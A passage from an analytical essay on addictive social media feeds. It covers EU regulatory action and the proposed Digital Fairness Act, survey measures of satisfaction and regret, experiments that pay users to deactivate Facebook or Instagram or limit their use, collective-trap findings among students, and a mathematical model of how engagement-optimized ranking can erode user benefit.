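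The Commission has used these powers against addictive design. In 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos and liking posts. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU and made a binding promise not to bring it back. The scheme illustrates the danger of paying people for time spent on an app. The Commission also opened proceedings against Meta in 2024, partly over features that may encourage addictive behaviour in children.

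In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that the main TikTok app broke the Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender. It suggested that TikTok would have to change the recommender and introduce effective screen breaks. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company may answer before any decision, so it doesn't establish what the Act requires. But the features listed include those that Judge Biedscheid felt unable to restrict.

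European legislators may soon address addictive design by name. In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act for children and the Digital Fairness Act for consumers generally. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid any business from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Commission could fine a company up to six per cent of its worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. Neither the European Parliament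 nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position on the proposal. If they adopt it, companies would have twelve months to comply after it enters into force.

The Commission already treats scrolling as economic behaviour. Its 2021 guidance on the existing directive includes a decision to keep scrolling through a feed among the consumer decisions that unfair practices can distort. This is close to the idea that users give their attention in exchange for a service, but it does not require settling the American argument about whether a free service involves a bargain.

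*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission's impact assessment also estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 for each person in the EU, and it covers subscription traps and other practices as well as feeds. But because the estimate counts lost time as a loss, it is closer to the reasoning behind a no-loss duty than anything in the American cases.

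The remedy is more modest. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the proposal would give people an off switch for addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but say parts of the text need clarifying or improving.

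Much depends on whether personalization is on or off by default. Under SB 976, it is off for Californian teenagers unless a parent turns it on. With an off switch, users get personalization until they turn it off themselves. Ana would need to find the switch on a calmer evening, because by eleven o'clock she is already scrolling.

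## What users say is worth their time

Arvind Narayanan told the New Mexico court that Meta could ask its users more often what they value. Some companies already ask, and researchers have tried questions that companies mostly don't ask. Asking has an advantage over watching what users do, because users can report things the company has no record of, such as the novel that Ana didn't read.

| Measure | Sample question or task | When people answer | Closest account of benefit |
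|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | During the video | Good experience |
| Worth | "Is this post worth your time?" | Mostly after the first reaction has passed | Considered desire |
| Regret | "I feel regret about this phone use session" (agree or disagree) | On leaving the app, or that evening | Considered desire, compared with the outside option |
| Chosen feed | Divide ten coins among posts, according to how much similar content you want in your ideal feed | Away from the feed, with time to think | Considered desire |

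None of the four measures objective goods directly. Someone can be satisfied with a dieting video that is making them ill.

### Asking about a single post

The satisfaction question comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the question appears below a video once the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of it. The viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" while the video keeps playing. Li and colleagues chose this wording because of the theory of experienced utility, which recommends asking people directly about an experience to learn how good it is for them.

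In 2019, Facebook began asking users whether posts were worth their time. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, explains that users mostly answer outside the moment of reacting to a post, so their answers give a fuller picture than likes or comments. The answer may also depend on what else the user could be doing, which the question doesn't specify. A passenger on a delayed train and a parent who should be asleep could both be right in giving opposite answers about the same post.

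Asking users about posts can also clarify why they tapped "like". Someone who taps "like" on a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, for example, may like the awards, the artist or the dress (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*).

However, users can be satisfied with each post and still regret how they spent the evening. Suppose Ana watches sixty one-minute videos and is satisfied with every one. A company that used only the satisfaction question would count sixty successes, but Ana may still wish she had stopped after twenty and picked up a novel, because a satisfying video can be worse than a good chapter.

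### Regret after a session

Regret comes closer to measuring what the no-loss duty requires, since people who regret an hour usually have in mind something better they could have done with it. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people aged 18 to 33, most of them undergraduates, for a week. When participants left a social media app, they answered a prompt about how much they regretted the session, how meaningful it had been and whether they had stayed for more or less time than intended.

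Across 1,445 sessions, the average regret was 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little below the midpoint. Ahmed and colleagues classify 34 per cent of the sessions as regretful, meaning only that a participant regretted them more than their own median session. If someone rated most sessions 1 and a few sessions 2, the sessions rated 2 would count as regretful.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, come closer to measuring how much use people regret. They sampled 3,946 app sessions from 17 Android users over a week. Participants gave their reason for opening each app, and software then took a screenshot every five seconds. Each evening, participants looked back through the day's sessions and rated their regret. In 181 of the sessions, they had opened a social media app to browse, and they rated at least half of these 5 or higher out of 7, meaning they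 at least somewhat agreed that they regretted the session. The median rating was 3 when they had opened an app to communicate and done only that. Seventeen volunteers can't establish a rate for the general population, though Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than half of social media sessions conflicted with other important goals.

Regret had similar predictors in the two studies. Guo's participants most regretted sessions they began without a specific goal. Within social media apps, they most regretted viewing recommended posts and comments, and least regretted messaging and searching. They also regretted longer sessions more. In Ahmed's study, staying longer than intended predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When Ahmed and colleagues put both into one model, the coefficient for length fell from 0.36 to 0.18, while the coefficient for overstaying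 barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.72. Participants also regretted sessions between midnight and ten in the morning about 0.3 points more than other sessions, after allowing for length.

One weakness of the result about overstaying is that participants reported what they had intended after the session, in the same short survey as their regret. Someone who is annoyed with themselves may easily decide that they only meant to stay for five minutes. A company could avoid this by asking at the start. Guo and colleagues did ask for people's reasons at the start, and participants who opened an app to communicate but drifted into other things reported only slightly more regret than those who didn't drift (averages of 3.02 and 2.87). Perhaps drifting bothers people less than staying too long.

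Regret is also not simply the opposite of benefit. In Ahmed's study, it correlated only weakly and negatively with how meaningful a session was (−0.18). The median session lasted 1.4 minutes, and a session that short, such as a glance at the football scores, may be neither meaningful nor regrettable. A company that aimed only to minimize regret could fill its feed with short, harmless, forgettable items.

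### The feed people would choose

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked people to build a whole feed. In a first survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same kinds of sources. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with them significantly more while scrolling.

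Twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 then took part in interviews. Each chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and described the values that should guide that person's feed. They ranked 15 real Facebook posts, discarding any they didn't want. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement.

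They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which compares two lists from the top down. For each depth d, let A(d) be the proportion of posts that the top d places of both lists have in common. The score is

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d)

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly lower positions lose weight. If one feed begins with posts A, B and C and another with B, A and D, the overlap is 0 at the first position, 1 over the first two and 2/3 over the first three. Identical feeds score 1, and feeds with nothing in common score 0.

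The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random selections from the same pool did (p = 0.01, with a moderately large effect size of −0.67). If engagement were unrelated to what participants valued, their feeds should have matched the engagement feed about as well as the random ones did. In this pool, then, ranking by engagement pushed up posts that participants wanted lower or not at all.

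But the study's design made this result more likely. Kim and colleagues left out four people who showed no gap between their coins and their behaviour, because they wanted to study how people understand the gap. They also filled the pool with contrasting sources, such as fact-checkers and conspiracy sites. The engagement feed reflected what Facebook users in general had reacted to, so it was much cruder than the personalized feeds on X or Instagram. And participants reacted in a hurry but built their feeds at leisure, so the difference in time may explain some of the gap.

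Kim and colleagues had participants build feeds for imaginary users, partly so that they wouldn't feel judged for their own tastes. But people often choose worthier things for others than for themselves. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, and only five mentioned entertainment. Kim and colleagues accept that participants may have answered differently than they would have about their own feeds.

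Four of the twenty built feeds that resembled the engagement feed. Two of them were thinking like a company that wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy feeds but didn't know which sources to trust. This is a problem for any company that relies on stated preferences, because a user can sincerely ask for accurate news yet be unable to recognize it.

### Who answers, and what they take the question to mean

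Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2 per cent of those questions. A million views therefore produce fewer than a hundred answers. The company never asks people who swipe away within a few seconds, so the answers probably leave out many of the videos viewers liked least.

Cunningham and colleagues count random sampling as an advantage of surveys, because a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement. But a company can't control which of the users it samples will reply. Statisticians can give extra weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, but this doesn't help if people skip the question for reasons the company can't see, such as being too absorbed or too bored to answer.

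Companies predict the missing answers, as Meta does for its question about worth. One platform at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation. Such predictions may still improve a ranking across millions of users, but they reveal little about what Ana thought of a particular post.

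Asking users more often would help, but every question takes some of the attention the survey is meant to protect. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* raises this problem for POPROX (2025), a news platform where researchers run experiments with unpaid volunteers who keep using it between studies.

Small changes in wording can also change survey results. In a survey by Jonathan Haidt and Will Johnson of 1,006 adults aged 18 to 27, 47 per cent wished that TikTok had never been invented and 50 per cent wished the same of X, according to The Express Tribune's *Gen Z surprisingly wish TikTok was never invented* (2024). The newspaper presented this as regret over social media use, although 52 per cent of the same people said social media had benefited their lives and only 29 per cent said it had harmed them. People can wish a platform had never been invented without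 regretting their own use of it, especially if many people use social media because others do, as Sunstein concludes in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026).

Platforms can rank in the opposite order depending on what users are asked. According to Fortune, only 15 per cent of Haidt and Johnson's respondents wished YouTube didn't exist, far fewer than said the same of X. Yet in Ahmed's study, people regretted their YouTube sessions more than those on any other app, with an average score of 3.80, compared with 2.53 for X. The samples differ and Ahmed's is tiny, but Ahmed also asked people about the last few minutes, rather than whether the world would be better without a platform.

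When users are asked about regret may also affect their answers. Guo and colleagues waited until the evening because regret involves comparing alternatives, which may take time to reflect on. By then, however, users may have forgotten how a session felt. Both regret studies also cite research showing that people have more regret about what they did in the short term, and about what they didn't do in the long term. Ana's irritation about a wasted evening may fade within a week, but ten years later she may be sorrier about all the novels she didn't get to.

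People may also say what they think they ought to want. In a YouGov survey, 60 per cent of those who used social media for more than five hours a day worried about how long they spent on it, but so did 31 per cent of those who used it for less than half an hour. Some of the light users may have cut down because they were worried. Others may have said they were worried because it seemed the respectable answer. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid such answers by not labelling posts as divisive or low in quality when they asked people to allocate coins. But giving three coins to a science article is easier than reading it, so people may still have favoured posts they would not read.

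### Tastes that the feed has formed

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what is available, as when Aesop's fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Such preferences are a problem for anyone who measures benefit by asking people, because people can come to be satisfied with very little.

Feeds might produce such preferences. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which people's behaviour trains the algorithm, the algorithm decides what they see, and what they see influences their behaviour. It adds that their values and sense of identity may change too. If Ana watches funny clips for two years, she may find clips more satisfying than she used to and long articles harder to enjoy. Her satisfaction scores would rise, and the company could present the rise as proof that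 its feed had improved.

Regret has a less obvious version of the same problem, because people regret missing only the alternatives they think of. If Ana gives up novels altogether, she will stop comparing her evenings with them, and her regret will fall even though she has lost more. The no-loss duty also becomes easier to meet as users' alternatives disappear, so a feed that left them with nothing better to do would always meet it.

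Not every taste that a feed forms is suspect. A person who learned to love opera from a persistent aunt doesn't love it any less for that. The recommendations Ellie House received helped her understand herself. A reasonable test is whether people would still endorse a taste if they knew how they had acquired it and had recently tried the alternatives. One way to find out would be to ask them again after a few weeks away from the feed. There is little evidence either way, since the POPROX researchers know of little or no published work on how people's experience of recommenders changes over time.

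### When the cost falls on someone else

A group of teenagers may find a video that mocks a classmate well worth their time. All four measures could record it as a success, because they rely only on answers from people who watched. Stray and colleagues warn that society may suffer if a recommender's designers focus only on the well-being of individual users.

Facebook has tried asking users whether posts are "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to Cunningham and colleagues, an internal analysis in 2020 found that posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. These answers are opinions, and users may call a post bad for the world because it helps a political party they oppose. But the question covers effects on other people, which satisfaction leaves out. A company can owe its users loyalty and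 still have duties to others, much as a lawyer may not lie to the court for a client.

### Whether behaviour is a better guide

Behaviour has many of the same faults as what users say, so these criticisms alone don't justify relying on engagement instead. Feeds shape habits too, and a user's taps don't reflect harm to others. Lerman argues that behavioural data over-represents fast, emotional reactions, because these are frequent and easy to predict. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

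Surveys and behaviour also tend to err in different directions. People who answer surveys may flatter themselves by asking for more science than they want. Behaviour is likely to overstate the value of whatever is hardest to stop watching, which is also what an advertising company would most like to show. That is a reason to be more suspicious of behaviour when the company chooses the measure, though the surveys may still be wrong.

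Li and colleagues defend their question by showing that viewers who were satisfied with a video also gave it more positive behavioural signals than they gave videos on average, and that dissatisfied viewers gave it fewer. This agreement shows that the answers aren't random, but it can't show that they are better than behaviour, because there would be no point in asking the question if the answers matched behaviour perfectly.

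Another test is whether people keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms can increase retention by adding survey answers to a ranking already based on predicted engagement. Returning to an app the next day is probably a calmer choice than tapping on the next video. But people with a compulsive habit also come back, so retention is least reliable for the users who most need the protection of a no-harm duty.

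A fairer comparison would give the same people several weeks with each of two feeds, one ranked by engagement and the other by users' answers about what was worth their time or what they regretted. They would then choose which feed to keep, at a calm moment, and could easily switch later. Researchers could also record outcomes that neither feed was designed to improve, such as how long people slept and how they spent their evenings. If people who had tried both feeds kept choosing one, and did at least as well with it on the other outcomes, that would be good evidence for the measure used to rank it. Someone who thinks benefit consists in good experience would also check people's mood through the day, and someone who believes in objective goods would test what they had learned.

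Such an experiment would have to be large, because Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Either the usual survey questions are too imprecise to measure how ranking affects people, or ranking affects them less than its critics think.

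## Experiments that price or remove social media

Economists have tested a much larger change than a new ranking by paying people to leave a social network for a few weeks. They measure how much money this takes and how those who leave fare. The results seem to conflict at first, since most users want a fair amount of money to leave, yet those who do tend to report feeling slightly better.

### Putting a price on a free service

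Economists usually measure what people gain from a product as consumer surplus, which *How much is social media worth* describes as the difference between the most a person would pay and the price they actually pay. If Ana would have paid $20 for her novel and it cost $12, her surplus is $8. Social networks charge no money, so researchers mostly measure willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which someone would give up a service for a set period.

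The better studies make real offers, because people can say anything when the question is hypothetical. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), students say how much they would need to be paid to turn off Instagram for four weeks. The researchers later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers imply that they would take it. Students therefore do best by answering truthfully. If Ana's true price is $40 but she says $60, she will miss a $50 offer that she would have been glad to accept, and if she says $20, she may end up leaving for $25.

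In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni asked people to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a set period in exchange for a stated sum. They varied the sum across many people to estimate what share would leave at each price. In the version published in 2019, the median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. They concluded that digital goods have produced large gains in well-being that GDP misses, because GDP counts what people spend and these services are free.

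To get a national figure, researchers multiply the average monthly price by the number of users and then by twelve. If 200 million Americans wanted an average of $50 to leave for a month, the surplus would be $120 billion a year. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) includes a calculation of this kind but warns that it may be too high. Part of the monthly price could be compensation for the trouble of finding other ways to keep in touch, which people wouldn't face again every month. Prices also depend on income. A student who is short of rent may accept $20 to leave a platform that a banker wouldn't leave for $200, even if the student would miss it more.

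Willingness to accept still improves on asking people whether they liked a post, because someone who names a price for a month without Instagram has to think about what they would do instead. The price is therefore a rough estimate of B − O, the benefit of the feed minus that of the outside option. A positive price suggests that the service meets the no-loss duty over the month, at least in the user's own judgement. But the price covers the month as a whole. If Ana also reads her feed on delayed trains, she might want $30 to give it up for a month even though the last forty minutes of every evening leave her worse off.

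Nearly all of these studies price a whole service. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) summarizes an exception, a field experiment in which Donnelly and co-authors compared personalized rankings with a single bestseller order for everyone. Personalization produced substantial consumer surplus, though some people gained much more than others. This is good evidence that a recommender can benefit people, but the experiment did not compare either ranking with time away from the screen. Surplus is also easier to estimate when people choose between products that cost money than when they tap on free posts.

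### What happens to people who leave

In 2018, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American midterm elections. Their study, published in 2020, found that deactivation freed about an hour a day. Participants said they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news afterwards but were less politically polarized.

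Their subjective well-being, meaning their own reports of how they felt and how satisfied they were with life, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people up three or four places.

After their month away, participants also put a lower value on future months of Facebook. They may have expected to miss it more than they did. Or the habit may have faded, in which case their original price partly reflected the discomfort of breaking it, as a smoker's price for a month without cigarettes would. Either way, the original price overstated what Facebook was worth to them.

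*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which academics ran with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. The 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who took part had all agreed to stay off the platform for $25 a week. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the groups differed for five weeks. Afterwards, all participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

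The people who stayed off Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of the three answers. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Some of the gain in the experiment may have come from the extra $125.

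Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, leaving Facebook reduced Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, and people seem to have spent all of it on other apps. The earlier study found a bigger shift to offline activities, but it relied on self-reports. The pandemic also limited what people could do offline in the autumn of 2020.

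So the Instagram experiment mostly compared Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. That may well be the right comparison if Instagram's users would otherwise use those apps. But it makes the no-loss duty very easy to meet, since a company need only be no worse than its rivals. If every company's feed were equally bad for users, an experiment that deactivated only one of them would not reveal it.

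The effects also differed between groups of users. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the comparisons need repeating. When the researchers estimated the effects from correlations in their own data, the results were biased in unpredictable directions. This is a reason for caution about the correlational studies behind many claims of harm, including some that courts have accepted.

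These results come from an unusual group of volunteers. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. The study excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave Facebook, and those people probably had the most to lose. Allcott and colleagues gave extra weight to under-represented groups, but weighting can't make up for the absence of people who value Facebook too much to take part.

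People can reasonably want money to give up Facebook even if it makes them slightly less happy, because they may use it to follow the news, sell furniture or keep up with a cousin abroad. So a better mood after leaving doesn't prove that they were losing by being on it, either. Someone who counts knowledge as good in itself would say that participants in the 2018 experiment lost something when they followed the news less closely.

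### Use that people would rather avoid

People may also want money to give up social media because they find it hard to stop using it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure how much social media use comes from this difficulty. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

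A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and usually couldn't be lifted on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they always used their phones exactly as much as they wanted.

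The researchers measured habit separately by paying some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. This reduction made them want to use the apps less, so after the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two results to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems. They take the 22 minutes as the direct effect of poor self-control, then add what habit contributes over time. As a rough calculation, if the after-effects of the payments kept shrinking at the same rate (19 minutes, 12, about 8 and so on), they would add up to about 52 minutes, nearly as much as the original cut of 56. A lasting cut of 22 minutes would therefore grow to about 42 as the habit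 weakened. The full model, which also allows for people giving too little attention to their own habits, gives 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use.

That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. The surveys also helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool alone would have had less effect. But when they reweighted the sample to look more like the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose. The experiment took place before short videos had spread to so many apps.

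In an update, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026, *Digital addiction*) find that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than a hundred for 13 per cent. A single time limit for everyone would therefore be pointless for some users and too generous for others.

They also estimate that the overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. That is far less than the consumer surplus from social media, which they put at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year for each platform. The overuse makes up a third of people's use, or 48 minutes a day. That comes to nearly 17 hours over three weeks, so the average excess hour costs about 27 cents. Most of this time seems to be only slightly worse than what users would have chosen in advance, though the estimate can't include harm that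 users didn't foresee.

Allcott and colleagues also suggest a way to tell an addictive feature from one that is simply engaging. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is there. A company could test autoplay this way by asking users in the morning whether they want it on that evening. If many said no but watched for hours whenever it was on, their viewing would be poor evidence that autoplay benefited them.

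### When everybody else is there

Even a person with perfect self-control might use a social network that they wish had never existed. Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students, using the offers described earlier. Students put a price on quitting TikTok or Instagram on their own for four weeks, and on having every participating student at their university quit at the same time. The table gives the average answers.

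| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, while the researchers also ask others to leave and some do | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students, according to current users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participating students, according to users and non-users together | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

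About 90 per cent of users wanted to be paid to leave a platform while others stayed. Yet 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. Among users who would prefer a platform not to exist, the most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out, cited by 76 per cent of those Instagram users and 40 per cent of those TikTok users.

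Suppose a student called Ben would value his evenings at 10 units if nobody on campus used TikTok. When everyone else uses it, his evenings are worth 7 if he joins in and 4 if he stays away, because he misses the jokes and the plans. Ben would need 3 units in compensation to quit on his own, but he would also pay up to 3 units for everyone to quit. A researcher who asked only how much he would need to quit on his own would record a benefit of 3, although TikTok has made Ben worse off by 3.

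Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that standard measures of consumer surplus are misleading for social media because they take everyone else's use as given. Willingness to accept, the payment a user would require to give up a platform, compares using the platform with being left out of it, and the platform is part of why being left out is so unpleasant. Users can therefore value access to a service without benefiting from its existence. Responses from students who didn't use the platforms support this explanation: 83 per cent of those not on TikTok and 56 per cent of those not on Instagram would pay something for a campus-wide break from the platform.

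The price may partly reflect students' concern for others, since someone might pay to get TikTok off campus because they believe it is bad for their classmates. The measures also don't match perfectly. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Only 5 per cent of students wished for a world without Maps, an app with no social side, so they weren't just tired of technology.

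It isn't clear how far the result applies to older people, who may care less about being left out. The students also priced a month in which only their own campus went without the platform. Their friends at home would still have been using it, so a wider break might have been worth more to them. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that helps groups spend time away from social media together, which gives them a commercial interest in the idea.

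### Which losses a company would have to prevent

Whether TikTok meets the no-loss duty depends on Ben's outside option. The company meets it if he would otherwise stay away while everyone else uses TikTok, since 7 is more than 4, but breaks it if the alternative is a campus where nobody uses TikTok, since 7 is less than 10.

If the duty used only the first comparison, a company could meet it by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to do this, and give the example of TikTok hiding comments from people without accounts. A sensible no-loss duty would at least stop a company from counting as part of its feed's value any losses it deliberately imposed on non-users.

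Using the second comparison for everything would hold a ranking system to a standard it can't meet. Reordering Ben's videos can't give him back a campus without TikTok. Closing the service would, but it would harm the many students who are glad it exists. Ben's problem calls for a collective solution, such as an agreement among students to stay offline at certain hours. Bursztyn and colleagues also discuss a tax on use, which could help non-users but make the platform less valuable to those who remained.

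The experiment with time limits supports a narrower duty that a company could carry out. Most people who could set limits did so, and their use fell. A company could let users set a limit in advance that they could still override, but with slight inconvenience. In some versions of the experiment, participants could extend a limit after waiting between two and twenty minutes, which gave the temptation time to pass.

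None of the deactivation experiments can show how a company should rank posts for people who stay within their limits. Deactivating Facebook removes the feed's ranking weights, but it also removes advertisements, birthday reminders and other people's holiday photographs. Allcott and colleagues cite evidence that Facebook worsened students' mental health when it spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed to rank.

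## Mathematical models of engagement and benefit

Economists and computer scientists have also studied feeds with mathematical models, which let them change the content and keep everything else the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that aims solely to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement, and finds that even this company can do harm.

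They compare it to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, the host could refill it with much less worry.

### A user with two systems

In the model, a user sees one item after another, and two systems inside the user decide whether to go on. The impulsive system reacts only to the latest item. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user moves to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective system decides.

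While the reflective system is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item, it would still gain from another with probability q. Once its interest ends, further items in that session are worth nothing to it. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of the outside option over the same time. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Ana's session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. Let L be the expected number of wanted items. She sees at least one, and with probability q she is then back where she started:

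L = 1 + qL, so L = 1/(1 − q)

When her interest ends, she leaves at once unless the last item appealed to the impulsive system. With probability p she goes on to an unwanted item, after which she runs the same risk again. The expected number of unwanted items, M, is

M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p)

The expected length of the session is the sum of the two:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

She gains v from each wanted item and gives up W for every item, so her expected net benefit is

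S = v/(1 − q) − W × T

Kleinberg and colleagues write this in the equivalent form (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), which separates her gain on the wanted items from her loss on the unwanted ones. S is the quantity B − O in the four duties, measured by the reflective system. The table uses q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
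| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The last row would not happen in the model. The reflective system is far-sighted, so it expects to lose 4 and doesn't open the app.

### How a well-meaning company goes wrong

Suppose the company tests a change that raises p from 0.5 to 0.8. Sessions grow from 11 items to 14. If the company takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users, it keeps the change, although Ana's benefit has fallen from 4 to 1. It can keep raising p to 5/6, where sessions last 15 items and her benefit is zero. If p rises any further, she quits, even though her engagement had climbed steadily until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in its moreishness, the most engaging feed always leaves the user with zero benefit.

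The company can't tell from average session length alone whether a change has helped or harmed Ana. Starting from p = 0, it could raise the average from 10 items to 11 by making the content moreish (p = 0.5), which would cut her benefit from 5 to 4. It could reach the same average by holding her real interest for longer (q = 10/11), which would raise her benefit to 5.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it learned only from engagement. A duty of loyalty would therefore not be enough to protect Ana, because a perfectly loyal company could still misread her.

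At p = 5/6 the company barely meets the no-loss duty, because Ana gets exactly what her outside option would have given her. This result depends on her foreseeing the unwanted items. A user who overlooked them would open the app at p = 0.9 expecting to gain 5, and would lose 4.

### When more engagement means more benefit

Engagement is a good guide under two conditions: no content is very moreish, and all content is worth about the same per item. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on the damage in that case. If p never exceeds a, and the value of an item always lies within b of some figure v₀, then with W = 1 the most engaging feed costs the user at most

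2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

compared with the best feed, where T is the session length under the best feed. With a = 0.1, b = 0.05, v₀ = 1.5 and T = 10, the loss is at most about 1.2 units.

Moreish content can also be good for people. A friend's posts may be hard to stop reading because the friend is funny. Suppose v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to p. Ana's benefit then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, and falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8 and to zero just below p = 0.9. She would be worse off if a company removed everything moreish than if it reduced p only to 0.5.

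Engagement can mislead a company even when users have perfect self-control. A cookery channel, for example, might stretch a short lesson into a long series. If p = 0, q rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and v falls from 1.5 to 1.2, sessions double from 10 items to 20, but the benefit drops from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, within their model, whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best feed, it is either more moreish or holds interest for longer with less value per item.

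### Rare tastes

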